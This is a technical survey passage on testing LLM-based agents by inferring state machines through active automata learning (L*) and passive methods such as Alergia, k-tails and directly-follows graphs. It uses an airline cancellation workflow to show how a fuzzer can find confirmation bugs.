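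Predicting failure also differs from guiding a fuzzer, because a classifier can do well using signs such as long sessions and repeated errors without ever separating S1 from S2. Finding the stale yes with a fuzzer requires that separation, which neither the 5-symbol nor the 17-symbol version of the airline agent provides.

### How consistently do language models assign labels?

Neither Lopez-Miguel and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report how often their models would give the same step the same label twice. The most direct measurement comes from Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*. They wrote a codebook of 24 actions for the retail agent of τ³-bench and had Claude Opus 5 label 32 sessions in two separate runs. They then computed the overlap:

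A = 2a / (2a + p + q)

Here a is the number of labels that both runs attached to the same message, p is the number that only the first run attached, and q is the number that only the second run attached. The runs produced 499 and 491 labels, with an overlap of 0.982. That leaves 18 unmatched labels, or about one for every two sessions.

Simple rules reproduced the labels for tool calls almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.997, so a language model adds little there. For the agent's written messages, the overlap between the two runs was 0.971, and for the least consistent label it was 0.816. When Li, Li and Cheng treated all 24 labels as one, the total overlap rose only to 0.986, so most of the disagreement was about how many actions a message contained rather than which ones.

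A single message can contain two activities. "Blue is available; would you like me to make that change?" both presents an option and asks for a decision. The airline agent does the same when it lists three bookings and asks which one to cancel. A labeller that must choose one activity may label such a message as presenting options in one session and as asking for a decision in the next, which splits one real state into two. Li, Li and Cheng allow several labels per message. A state machine would then need a separate symbol for each combination of labels.

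Two runs of one model can also make the same mistake, and Li, Li and Cheng had no human labels to compare with. Results vary widely in studies that do have them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared the labels that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave to 56 agent steps with one person's labels. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 for broad groups such as planning and retrieval, and 0.30 for finer actions. The sample is small, but these scores are far too low for building a state machine.

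*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on an easier task, labelling 20 sentences from research papers that describe what agents do. Agreement between the model and a person, corrected for chance, was 0.74 for ten broad actions and 0.71 for 46 finer ones. Agreement between two people was 0.87 and 0.72, so the human labellers were also less consistent with the larger alphabet.

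A tester of agents also needs the label to stay the same when the wording changes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) tested this on ordinary chat replies by running the same prompts five times on three small models. The wording varied, but on average 88.6 to 96.7 percent of the labels stayed the same, depending on the model. The other labels may have changed because of labelling errors or real changes in behaviour, and a tester would want to keep only the real changes.

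All these figures are for a fixed list of labels. ATLAS and AgentEval also have the model invent the list, which adds another source of variation. When Li, Li and Cheng began without a list, four separate runs proposed 98 different label names for 32 sessions. The researchers reduced these to 29 groups and then to 19 actions, and four more rounds, each on fresh sessions, brought the list to its final 24. They then froze the list and applied it to 244 more sessions. The model proposed a new label or declined to choose one for only eight of the 4,058 records. For a retail agent, at least, a small fixed alphabet seems to cover nearly everything the agent does, and a tester who keeps it fixed can compare state machines inferred in different weeks.

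## Can the state machine be learned by querying the agent?

Once the alphabet is fixed, a tester can infer a state machine from recorded sessions or from new sessions chosen for the purpose. The second approach, which the Bluetooth fuzzer used, is called active automata learning. Its best-known algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

L\* originally learned automata that only accept or reject a sequence. Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, credit the version for Mealy machines to Niese. This version uses two kinds of query. An output query resets the system, sends a sequence of inputs and records the outputs. An equivalence query checks whether a finished machine, called the hypothesis, behaves exactly like the system. The answer is yes or a counterexample, an input sequence on which their outputs differ.

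### Filling the observation table

L\* stores the replies in an observation table. Each row represents a prefix, the sequence of messages that the tester sends first, and each column represents a suffix that follows it. Each cell holds the reply to the last message. For the airline agent, the suffixes are the single messages I (gives a valid user ID), C (asks to cancel) and Y (says yes). The first row has an empty prefix, so its three cells hold the replies to I, C and Y when each is sent alone in a fresh session.

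L\* then adds rows for the prefixes I, C and Y to find where each message leads. The rows for C and Y match the first row, so those messages seem to leave the agent where it was. The row for I is different because, after I, the agent answers C by asking for confirmation. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) defines a table as closed if every one-step extension has the same row as some prefix that already counts as a state. This table is not closed yet, so L\* makes I a state and adds rows for II, IC and IY. The row for IC is also new, as is the row for ICY one step later. The three extensions of ICY all repeat its row, which closes the table.

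| Prefix that becomes a state | Reply to I | Reply to C | Reply to Y | Other prefixes with this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty (S0) | lists bookings | asks for an ID | asks what is wanted | C, Y |
| I (S1) | lists bookings | asks for confirmation | asks what is wanted | II, IY, ICI |
| IC (S2) | lists bookings | repeats the request to confirm | cancels the booking | ICC |
| ICY (S3) | lists bookings | says "already cancelled" | asks what is wanted | ICYI, ICYC, ICYY |

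The full table has 13 rows and 39 cells. The tester can fill it with 27 sessions totaling 99 messages, because a long session also includes the replies for the shorter sequences it begins with. Each distinct row becomes a state of the hypothesis, and the extensions give the arrows. For example, ICI has the same row as I, so the message I takes the agent from S2 back to S1. The result is the airline agent's four-state machine.

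If the agent has the stale yes fault, L\* finds it without relying on chance. The cell for prefix ICI and suffix Y is the sequence I, C, I, Y, where the faulty agent cancels the booking. The row for ICI matches no other row, so L\* makes it a fifth state. 33 sessions are enough to fill the larger table. L\* doesn't mark the new state as a fault, so the tester still has to notice that there should be no state in which a yes cancels the booking just after the agent has listed the bookings.

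### What the closed table can miss

Suppose the harness has a different fault. It correctly clears the pending cancellation when the customer gives her ID again, but when she asks to cancel a second time, it sets another flag, which stays set until a booking is cancelled. The sequence I, C, C, I, Y then cancels a booking without a fresh confirmation.

The table contains ICC followed by each single message, but not this sequence. Those three replies are all correct, so ICC gets the same row as IC. L\* therefore treats the two as one state, and the resulting machine wrongly predicts that the final yes will only make the agent ask what is wanted, even though all 39 cells in the table are correct.

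An equivalence query would return I, C, C, I, Y as a counterexample. L\* adds its prefixes to the table and finds that IC and ICC have the same row but lead to different rows after another I. It then adds a column for the suffix I, Y to separate them. The finished table has six distinct rows, two of which exist only because of the fault.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a black box, so testers approximate it with conformance tests, which are sequences generated from the hypothesis and run as ordinary output queries. Kruger and colleagues explain that some wrong machine would pass any finite set of tests, so a guarantee has to assume a limit on the number of states. A test suite is k-complete if it exposes every wrong hypothesis whenever the real system has at most k more states than the hypothesis.

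A standard way to build such a suite is to take the route to each known state, add every possible sequence of k + 1 inputs, and finish with inputs that identify the state reached. For the airline agent, C is enough to identify the state, because each of the four states answers it differently. The number of tests is then at most

4 × 3^(k+1)

where 4 is the number of known states and 3 the number of inputs. That makes 36 tests if the tester allows for one hidden state, 108 for two and 324 for three. The suite for two hidden states contains I, C, C, I, Y, C and so exposes the fault. Each further state multiplies the number of tests by the size of the input alphabet. With ten inputs instead of three, allowing for two hidden states would take up to 4,000 tests.

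Random sampling requires less testing but gives a weaker guarantee. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), an analysis of the security architecture Sancus, replaces the equivalence query with a growing number of sampled sequences and derives a probabilistic bound on the remaining errors. Such a bound limits how often the machine is wrong on sequences like the sampled ones. The machine that misses the double request is wrong on one of the 243 five-message sequences, or 0.4 percent, so it would satisfy a bound of 1 percent even though that sequence loses a customer her seat.

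This checking makes up most of the work in active learning. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) found that equivalence tests accounted for 89.1 percent of all tests with conventional learners. It also found no consistent winner among L\* and three newer algorithms with better theoretical bounds, because a lucky or unlucky round of equivalence tests affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

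### Misread replies

L\* assumes that every cell is correct. With an agent, each cell depends on a labeller that turns a free-text reply into a symbol. Suppose it misreads 2 percent of the cells, roughly the rate at which the two labelling runs by Li, Li and Cheng disagreed, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong cell is

1 − 0.98³⁹ ≈ 0.55

so more than half of all attempts would produce a faulty table. The damage can also spread. If the labeller mistakes the last reply in I, C, Y, I, Y for a cancellation, ICYI gets a row of its own. L\* makes it a state and adds three more rows, whose nine cells need nine new sessions, and the labeller may misread those too.

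Repeating each query and taking the majority answer, as the Bluetooth fuzzer does, makes such errors much rarer. With five readings, a cell is wrong only if at least three readings are wrong, which happens about 0.008 percent of the time. The chance of any error in the table falls to about 0.3 percent, but the number of sessions rises from 27 to 135.

This calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. A language model that misreads "I can cancel that for you" as a completed cancellation will probably make the same mistake in all five readings. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* presents CAPAL, a variant of L\* for this kind of error, in which the answer to a query may be wrong but never changes. CAPAL still learns the correct automaton if it receives valid counterexamples to its hypotheses, but a tester of agents has no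 reliable source of those. For a machine this small, it is probably better to have a person check all 39 labels in the finished table.

### Agents that behave in two ways

When the labels are right but the agent's behavior varies, a majority vote can discard a real fault. Suppose the agent in S1 usually answers C by asking for confirmation, but in one session out of ten it cancels the booking immediately. The fault will appear in at least one of five readings about 41 percent of the time, but the majority vote will record the correct reply about 99 percent of the time.

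More frequent variation causes a different problem. The table records the agent's response to a yes in S2 twice, once after I, C and once after I, C, C. If the agent acts on the yes in only 60 percent of sessions and otherwise asks again, two majority votes of five readings each will disagree about 43 percent of the time. When they disagree, L\* splits S2 into two states that do not exist in the agent.

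One response is to use an algorithm that learns a nondeterministic Mealy machine, which allows several outputs for the same state and input. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) presents an algorithm that learns a Markov decision process, in which the tester chooses the input and the system responds with certain probabilities. Such a machine fits an agent much better than an ordinary Mealy machine does. It could record, for example, that C in S1 leads to a confirmation request 90 percent of the time and to a cancellation the other 10 percent.

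It also needs far more data. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a reply that occurs one time in ten, a tester has to send the same sequence 29 times. Doing this for the whole table takes 783 sessions, and estimating the probabilities with any accuracy takes more.

Ferreira and colleagues' framework, CEAL, keeps the ordinary Mealy machine but lets the learner recover from conflicts. They define a conflict as an answer that contradicts an earlier one in a way no machine of the chosen type can express. For a Mealy machine, that happens when the same inputs produce different outputs. A conventional learner cannot retract an observation it has already used, so it has to start again and repeat its queries.

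CEAL puts a component called the Reviser between the learner and the system. The Reviser stores all observations in a tree and uses them to answer the learner's queries when it can. When a new reply conflicts with an old one, the Reviser keeps either the more recent or the more frequent reply. It then restarts the learner, which rebuilds its table from the tree without rerunning old tests.

Ferreira and colleagues compared CEAL with the conventional approach on 36 machines from earlier studies of real systems, adding random errors to the inputs or the outputs. The machines had 4 to 66 states and 7 to 22 inputs. CEAL learned the correct machine in 95.5 percent of runs, compared with 79.5 percent for conventional learners, largely because it needed fewer repeats of each query.

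The experiment allowed up to 10 million queries per run, more than any agent tester can make. Its errors were random symbol replacements, so every conflict had one true answer. But when an agent sometimes skips the confirmation, both answers are true because the agent does behave both ways. A tester who uses CEAL on an agent should therefore log the replies that the Reviser discards, since some may be failures.

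### Large input alphabets

L\* tries every input in every state, so inputs with many possible values, such as refund amounts, are a particular problem for it. Symbolic learners label a transition with a condition, such as "the amount is at most $100", instead of listing each value. The algorithm by Irie and colleagues uses a small set of concrete inputs and generalises them into conditions such as intervals. When a counterexample shows that a condition is wrong, the algorithm adds another concrete input.

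Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, choose the concrete inputs in advance. They need at least one input from every possible overlap between conditions, and enough inputs from each overlap to separate any two output formulas that differ there. In one example, six conditions divide up the integers, and the four values −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough to represent them.

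With this method, complete conformance tests can answer the equivalence query only if the system is deterministic and resets reliably, and the tester knows an upper limit on the number of distinguishable states. Huang and Peleska expect to find the possible conditions by analyzing the program's code. An agent's harness may allow such an analysis, but the agent's language model has no list of conditions to extract.

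Their conditions also depend only on the current input. The method therefore does not cover a condition like "the refund equals the price paid", which compares the current message with a price from an earlier turn. The tester would have to make that comparison separately and give the learner two inputs, one for a matching refund request and one for any other.

Symbolic learners don't solve the problem of wording either. To send C, the tester must choose an actual sentence, and the agent may respond differently to "Please cancel my booking" and "I don't think I can make this trip". Using one fixed sentence per symbol makes the answers more consistent, but the machine then describes the agent's behaviour only for those sentences. The tester can vary the wording later, when fuzzing from the states L\* found.

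### Does query learning suit agents?

Several groups that infer state machines from agents have rejected learning them through queries. Lin and colleagues write that active learning needs membership and equivalence queries "that a conversational target does not answer". Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) argue in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* that nobody can query a computer-use agent thousands of times while it operates a live interface. Cho and colleagues add that L\* needs an oracle, which someone working only from recorded sessions does not have.

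Lin and colleagues are right about equivalence queries, but their objection to output queries is too strong. Their own tester, AgentEval, can start a fresh session, and it can send a message and return the reply. An output query needs only these two operations and the labelling that AgentEval already does. No black box can answer equivalence queries, but the 2022 fuzzer still learned the state machines of Bluetooth devices, which are black boxes too. Cho and colleagues' point applies to recorded sessions, but a fuzzer can query the live agent.

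The more serious objection is the time and money required. The airline example is tiny. An agent with 20 states and 10 inputs would need 1,810 sessions to fill the same kind of table, if single messages are enough to tell its states apart. AgentEval took 52 minutes for at most 62 sessions on the airline agent. At that pace, filling the larger table once would take about 25 hours, without repeats or conformance tests. Reading every cell five times would take more than five days. A tester could run sessions in parallel, but would still have to pay for the model calls and provide a clean copy of the database for each session.

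Sharma and colleagues avoid these costs by learning from two to ten successful runs. In their case study, a model built from three runs correctly separated 14 failing runs from 11 passing ones, but the test was easy because the failures came from a machine that lacked the required software extension. Their model contains the steps that every successful run must pass through, so it is useful for checking a finished run but doesn't show what the agent does when a customer sends an unexpected message in a certain state. L\* can provide that information because it tests every input in every state.

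Recent work has lowered the number of queries. According to *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026), the newer L# algorithm learns a Mealy machine with n states and k inputs in O(k·n² + n·log m) queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. This count excludes the conformance tests needed to find the counterexamples.

Kruger and colleagues reduce both parts for systems with persistent errors, in which one error output is followed only by more errors. The tester can end a sequence once such a system has rejected a message. If the tester also has a description of exactly which sequences lead to errors, it can skip many tests. For one hypothesis in a toy version of the internet security protocol TLS, the number of tests falls from seven to one. Kruger and colleagues report savings of about one order of magnitude with limited knowledge of the errors and several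 orders with strong knowledge.

Agents benefit less, because most of their refusals are not persistent. After the airline agent has asked for an ID, the customer can give one and carry on. A transfer to a human representative does end the agent's part in the session, so a tester can stop there. Using the written policy as the description of errors would be a mistake. Under the policy, a yes without an open request has no effect, so the learner would skip the sequences that reveal a stale yes. Kruger and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every sequence that the description rules out actually produces an error.

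*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) points out that a finite machine cannot represent a system whose behaviour depends on an unbounded history, such as a running count of requests. Better algorithms cannot remove this limit. An agent whose replies depend on every detail of a growing conversation may be such a system, in which case L\* would keep finding new states until the tester stopped it. This matters less in short sessions, where a finite machine can still describe everything the tester can observe.

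As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of learning a state machine by querying a language-model agent. The nearest work on agents is ATLAS, in which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues infer state machines from recorded runs rather than by querying. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) and *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) apply automata learning to standalone language models. The first uses a version of L\* in which each query sends a string and returns the model's probabilities for the next symbol. The learner treats two strings as equivalent if the model gives similar enough next-symbol probabilities after each, and after any continuation added to both.

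Such a query returns the probabilities themselves, so the randomness of sampled text does not affect the table. Someone testing an agent usually lacks this advantage, because they see one sampled reply at a time, produced after several model calls and tool results. These works show that L\* can be adapted to language models, but they do not address the harder problems of agents: resetting the data, labelling the replies and paying for the sessions.

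Whether querying is practical therefore depends on how much of the agent the tester tries to learn. A tester limited to about sixty sessions cannot learn a whole customer-service agent this way, but can learn one workflow with three or four inputs. Filling the table once for such a workflow takes 27 sessions, and 135 sessions allow a vote on every cell. A tester could reserve L\* for the few workflows that make irreversible changes, such as cancellations and refunds, run it on a copy of the system, and keep every minority reply for inspection.

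## How is a state machine built from recorded sessions?

Passive learning infers a state machine from existing sessions, which can come from real customers or from a tester's exploration. It doesn't need to query the agent as L\* does, but a log covers only the messages that people happened to send. For example, if nobody said yes before the agent had asked for confirmation, the log doesn't show how the agent would have responded.

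### Gold's result

A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold concerns a learner that receives examples of an unknown language one at a time and can revise its guess after each one. A language here is a set of sequences, such as all the sessions an agent can produce. The learner succeeds if it makes finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps the right one. Gold proved that if a class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in the class from positive examples alone. The regular languages, which finite state machines can describe, form such a class.

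Suppose a log has sessions in which the customer asks to see her bookings once, twice and three times. The agent may repeat the list as often as she asks, or the harness may end the session at some limit. If the learner wrongly guesses that there is no limit, no later session will contradict it. A negative example, a sequence the agent cannot produce, would expose the mistake. If the learner instead always takes the highest number so far as the limit, and there is none, it will have to keep raising its guess.

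Logs contain no negative examples, meaning sequences the agent cannot produce. Cho and colleagues point out that even failed sessions count as positive examples, because the agent did produce them. Any machine that allows sequences beyond the recorded sessions is therefore partly a guess.

### The prefix tree

Three short sessions with the airline agent, all about the same booking, show how the methods work. The customer's messages are again I (gives a valid user ID), C (asks to cancel) and Y (says yes). The agent's activities are L (lists the bookings), R (requests confirmation), X (cancels the booking) and A (says "already cancelled").

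| Session | Customer's messages | Agent's activities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I, C, Y | L, R, X |
| 2 | I, C, Y, I, C | L, R, X, L, A |
| 3 | I, C, I, C, Y | L, R, L, R, X |

Most passive methods begin with a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning of a session. The tree for these sessions has nine nodes. The last column gives the agent's real state, which the tester does not know.

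| Node | Activities so far | Sessions that reach it | What comes next | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | L (3) | S0, unidentified |
| 1 | L | 3 | R (3) | S1, identified |
| 2 | L, R | 3 | X (2), L (1) | S2, awaiting confirmation |
| 3 | L, R, X | 2 | L (1), end (1) | S3, cancelled |
| 4 | L, R, X, L | 1 | A (1) | S3, cancelled |
| 5 | L, R, X, L, A | 1 | end (1) | S3, cancelled |
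| 6 | L, R, L | 1 | R (1) | S1, identified |
| 7 | L, R, L, R | 1 | X (1) | S2, awaiting confirmation |
| 8 | L, R, L, R, X | 1 | end (1) | S3, cancelled |

The tree allows the recorded sessions and no others. It has no path for a customer who changes her mind twice before confirming, because no customer in the log did that. To cover new sessions, the learner has to merge nodes.

One merge can force others, which *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) calls implied merges. If the learner merges nodes 1 and 6, which both continue with R, it must also merge nodes 2 and 7, which R leads to. Otherwise R would lead from one state to two different states. Nodes 2 and 7 both continue with X, so the learner must merge nodes 3 and 8 as well. All three merges are correct in this case.

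### Merging nodes with the same short future

Biermann and Feldman published the k-tails method in 1972. According to *Efficient Induction of Finite State Automata* (2013), it merges two states if exactly the same sequences of up to k steps can follow them.

With k = 1, the method reduces the nine nodes to six states. It correctly merges nodes 1 and 6, since only R follows either. But it also merges node 0, the start of the session, with node 3, where the agent has just cancelled the booking, because only L follows either. The resulting machine allows the sequence L, R, X, L, R, X, in which the agent cancels the same booking twice, whereas the real agent would have said "already cancelled".

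Setting k = 2 avoids this mistake but also prevents nearly all the merging. Nodes 1 and 6 stay separate because the customer interrupted the confirmation after node 1 but not after node 6. Only nodes 5 and 8 merge, because both sessions happened to end there. The machine has eight states and still has no path for the customer who changes her mind twice.

*Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A small k causes false merges, and a large k leaves too many states. The machine may also be nondeterministic, because k-tails ignores everything beyond k steps. With k = 1, an L from the merged start state can lead to a state where R follows or to one where A follows.

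### Merging nodes with the same last activity

A directly-follows graph, which comes from the analysis of business processes, needs no k. It has one node per activity and an edge from one activity to another if the second ever came right after the first. This is equivalent to merging all prefix-tree nodes reached by the same activity, regardless of what comes next.

For the airline sessions, this gives a start node and one node each for L, R, X and A. The numbers are transition counts.

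| From | To |
|---|---|
| start | L (3) |
| L | R (4), A (1) |
| R | X (3), L (1) |
| X | L (1) |
| A | none |

The graph allows sessions in which the customer changes her mind any number of times. However, it has only one node for listing the bookings (L), which the agent does both before and after the cancellation (X). A request for confirmation (R) can always follow this node, so the graph also allows a double cancellation, L, R, X, L, R, X. Each transition in this sequence occurred in a recorded session, but no single session contained the whole sequence.

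The graph puts the session in the same node after I, C, I as after I alone, so it also hides the condition behind the stale yes. AFLNet's states would hide it too. A tester who takes the shortest route to that node and then sends Y would get a harmless question.

In AgentEval, Lin and colleagues use this kind of graph. Each node is an agent activity, and each edge records the user actions that led from one activity to the next. In the airline example, both edges out of L would carry the label "asks to cancel", although one leads to R and the other to A. The repeated label means either that the agent varies its response or that the node combines two conditions that the tester should separate.

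Cho and colleagues include the customer's messages and the tool results among the activities. They also delete any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it is the only one leaving its node. In the small example, this rule would delete the step from L to A, and the graph would then allow the double cancellation but not the correct refusal. A log of several hundred sessions loses much less, but the rule is still a poor choice for a fuzzer because it could remove a stale yes that occurs only once.

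### Merging nodes with similar frequencies

Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina introduced in 1994, compares how often each continuation occurred. Suppose n₁ sessions reached one node and f₁ of them continued with a certain activity, while n₂ sessions reached another node and f₂ continued with it. The two nodes are compatible on that activity if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

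The left side is the difference between the two observed frequencies. The right side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one. This limit shrinks as the nodes receive more visits. The tester chooses α, and a smaller α leads to more merging. Alergia applies the test to every activity and to the end of the session, then repeats it for the nodes that follow. It merges two nodes only if all the tests succeed.

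The original algorithm can merge states reached by different activities. Lopez-Miguel et al. and Cho et al. used a version that labels each state and merges only states with the same label. If every test succeeds, this version produces exactly the directly-follows graph.

That is what happens with the three airline sessions. Node 1 is the list before the cancellation and node 4 is the list after it. R follows node 1 every time and never follows node 4, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. With α = 0.05, the right side is

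1.36 × (1/√3 + 1/√1) ≈ 2.14

The nodes are therefore compatible, and Alergia merges them. No two nodes in this log could fail the test, because even with three visits each the right side is 1.57, and the left side, a difference between two proportions, can't exceed 1.

If the log contains ten copies of each session, thirty sessions reach node 1, ten reach node 4, and the right side falls to 0.68. The difference is still 1, so Alergia keeps the nodes separate. The final machine has six states, one more than the directly-follows graph. The extra state is the list after the cancellation. Its only continuation is "already cancelled", so the machine no longer allows the agent to cancel the booking twice.

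At this α, Alergia needs eight visits to each of two nodes to separate them if their futures are completely different. If the frequencies differ by only 20 percentage points, it needs 185 visits to each. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran Alergia on 20 sessions per task and got machines with 41 and 57 states for two of the tasks. Few nodes deep in a tree of 20 sessions get many visits, so most of those states probably represent different labels rather than hidden conditions behind the same label.

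With enough data, frequencies provide a way around Gold's result. If hundreds of customers ask to cancel a booking again and the agent never requests confirmation, that is good evidence that it won't. Alkhammash, Polyvyanyy and Moffat (2023) note in *Stochastic Directly-Follows Process Discovery Using Grammatical Inference* that Alergia identifies any probabilistic regular language from positive examples in the limit, with probability one. This guarantee assumes an unlimited supply of sessions and does not establish how many are enough.

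The frequencies also depend on how customers behave. If people who have changed their minds once are less likely to ask for a cancellation again, Alergia may split a state in which the agent behaves the same way every time. A fuzzer makes this worse because it deliberately sends unusual messages. IOAlergia, a variant that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest for other uses of their method, learns a machine with separate inputs and outputs. It compares how often each reply follows the same message, so the tester's choice of messages has less influence on the states.

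### Using contradictions as evidence

RPNI, short for regular positive and negative inference, merges nodes unless the result contradicts the data. It was originally designed for logs with negative examples, but von Berg and Aichernig explain that it can also learn Mealy machines from pairs of inputs and outputs. A deterministic machine in a given state always produces the same output for the same input, so RPNI cannot merge two nodes that have different outputs for the same input.

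Under this rule, RPNI can separate the two lists of bookings from a single session, without needing ten sessions of each kind. The agent answers C by requesting confirmation at node 1 and by saying "already cancelled" at node 4.

But RPNI merges everything else it can. On the three airline sessions, it produces two states, roughly "not yet cancelled" and "cancelled". It combines S0, S1 and S2 because no customer in the log asked to cancel before giving an ID or said yes too early. In this machine, a yes at the start of a session cancels the booking. Nothing in the log rules this out, but sending the agent that one message would show it is wrong.

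Like L\*, RPNI assumes a deterministic agent, so it would infer a second state from an occasional skipped confirmation. Alergia would record both replies with their frequencies.

### Results on recorded agent sessions

Cho and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods on AI agents. They built each machine from 80 percent of the sessions in a dataset and tested it on the rest. Across all twelve datasets, their directly-follows machines had 7 to 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997, so they could follow almost every step of the held-out sessions. Each machine took less than a second to build.

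The table shows the number of states for five of the datasets. The first three come from τ²-bench. An asterisk means RPNI reached its 120-second time limit before it finished merging.

| Dataset | Activities | Directly-follows | Alergia | k-tails, k = 1 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 17 | 18 | 23 | 38 | 6,506\* |
| Retail | 18 | 19 | 25 | 47 | 14,249\* |
| Telecom | 42 | 43 | 75 | 211 | 63,897\* |
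| SWE-agent | 24 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 59,510\* |
| WebArena | 24 | 25 | 149 | 25 | 382 |

RPNI left more than 10,000 states on seven of the twelve datasets, and Cho and colleagues report compression of up to 3,036 times relative to its machines. The comparison is not very informative because most of the RPNI machines are prefix trees that the program had barely begun to merge. The logs also contained no negative examples, so under the rule that von Berg and Aichernig describe, nothing would prevent RPNI from merging all the nodes into one. EDSM, a related method that ranks possible merges by the evidence for them, did produce a machine with a single state, which accepted every session.

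Alergia is a fairer comparison because it is designed for positive examples. It matched the replay fitness of the directly-follows machines with one to six times as many states. Cho and colleagues regard the additional states as unnecessary splits, and some may be. *FlexFringe* (2022), a paper on a tool for learning such machines, notes that testing each pair of nodes separately can prevent merges that a single test of the whole merge would allow. But some of the airline machine's five extra states might reflect real differences, such as a list of bookings before and after a cancellation. Cho and colleagues do not report what the extra states represent.

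The alphabet alone fixes the number of states in a directly-follows machine, so the small size of these machines is not a finding about the agents. The empirical finding is that new sessions rarely contain a pair of neighbouring activities that the log lacks, though this requires a fairly large log. A transition that appears in one session out of ten has a 28 percent chance of being absent from twelve sessions, the number AgentEval uses.

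Cho and colleagues also tested sequences that should fail, because a machine that accepts everything would also have high replay fitness. On the eight real datasets with outcome labels, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9 percent of sessions whose activities had been shuffled. A machine rejects a sequence if there is any step it cannot follow, so these tests are easy to pass when sessions are long. Even a machine that allowed half of all possible pairs of consecutive activities would accept only about one in 500,000 random sequences of 20 activities.

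Small changes to real sessions are harder to detect. The airline machine rejected 93 percent of sessions in which two neighbouring activities had been swapped, 90 percent with one activity inserted, 78 percent with one replaced and 77 percent with one deleted. On the telecom dataset, it rejected only 61 percent of sessions with a deletion. Deletions matter most to a tester, because an agent that skips a check produces a session with an activity missing. The double cancellation would also pass, since it uses only pairs from the log. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss any sequence whose neighbouring pairs look normal.

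They also measured how well the machines predict the next activity, using cross-entropy in bits (lower is better). On five datasets, the directly-follows machine averaged 0.93 bits, compared with 2.44 for a model based only on how common each activity was. A model based only on the previous activity scored within 0.0009 bits of the machine on all twelve datasets, because the machine's state is the previous activity. The best method also used the seven most recent activities and averaged 0.73 bits.

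The predictions can still be useful. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict an agent's next activity. On all eight datasets they tested, it did better when given the transition probabilities and common continuations from the current state than when given typical sequences from successful sessions. The improvement ranged from 0.8 percentage points on the airline dataset to 25.3.

### Are these nodes really states?

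In automata theory, two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes methods that use the same idea, grouping histories by the futures that can follow them. A node in a directly-follows graph meets this definition only if, once the last activity is known, earlier activities make no difference to what can follow.

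SWE-agent's next activity depends on more than the previous one. Cho and colleagues estimated that 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next activity remain when the previous one is known, and 0.80 bits when the previous two are known. Knowing a third makes almost no further difference. They also write that two sessions with the same activities in a different order end in distinct states, but this is true only if the last activities differ.

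A more serious problem with the airline machine is that its alphabet has only one symbol for everything the customer writes, so a session in which the agent cancels a booking in response to "hello" could have perfect replay fitness.

These nodes are more accurately described as positions in a conversation. A position is easy to recognise and gives the tester a starting point, but the agent can be in several different conditions at the same position.

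Such a coarse model is reasonable when the log is small, because finer states divide the same sessions among more nodes. Cho and colleagues predicted failures better from the directly-follows states than from Alergia's on eight of nine datasets. But a model with more than one node per activity can still be small. Alkhammash and colleagues used Alergia on logs from real business processes and found graphs that were smaller and more accurate than those of a leading directly-follows method. They searched for good parameter settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best settings found so far.

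A simple improvement is to define each state by the last two activities. In the airline example, this separates a list that follows a cancellation from one that follows a request for confirmation, and both from the list at the start of the session. The graph then excludes the double cancellation. It also gives the stale yes its own node, because the pending request comes immediately before the list. But 17 activities can form up to 289 pairs, and no fixed number of activities per state is enough for every fault. For example, the fault that requires two requests to cancel would need states defined by the last three activities.

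## How does the inferred machine choose and change the next test?

An inferred machine gives a fuzzer a list of states and, for each one, the messages that have led there before. The fuzzer then repeats one loop until its budget runs out:

```
explore the agent and build the machine from the labelled sessions
seeds = the exploratory sessions

while budget remains:
    choose a state from the machine
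    choose a seed that reaches it; the part up to the state is the route
    start a fresh session and replay the route
    if the last reply does not fit the state:
        label the session, add it to the machine and go back to the top
    mutate the message that came next in the seed
    send the result, then the rest of the seed
    label the replies and ask the oracle for a verdict
    add new states and transitions to the machine
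    if the session showed something new, store it as a seed
    if the verdict is "fail", save the session for a person to check
```

To reach S2 in the airline agent, the fuzzer replays I, C (the customer gives her ID and asks to cancel) and checks that the agent's last reply is a request for confirmation. It then inserts a second I before the customer's yes (Y), as in the AFLNet example. This triggers the stale yes, and the fuzzer stores the session because it contains a new transition. The oracle decides whether the cancellation was wrong, since a new transition can also be correct behaviour not seen before.

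This is AFLNet's loop with an added check that the replay worked. The fuzzer needs this check because an agent's replies vary. If a replay fails, the fuzzer can still learn from the resulting session as it can from any other.

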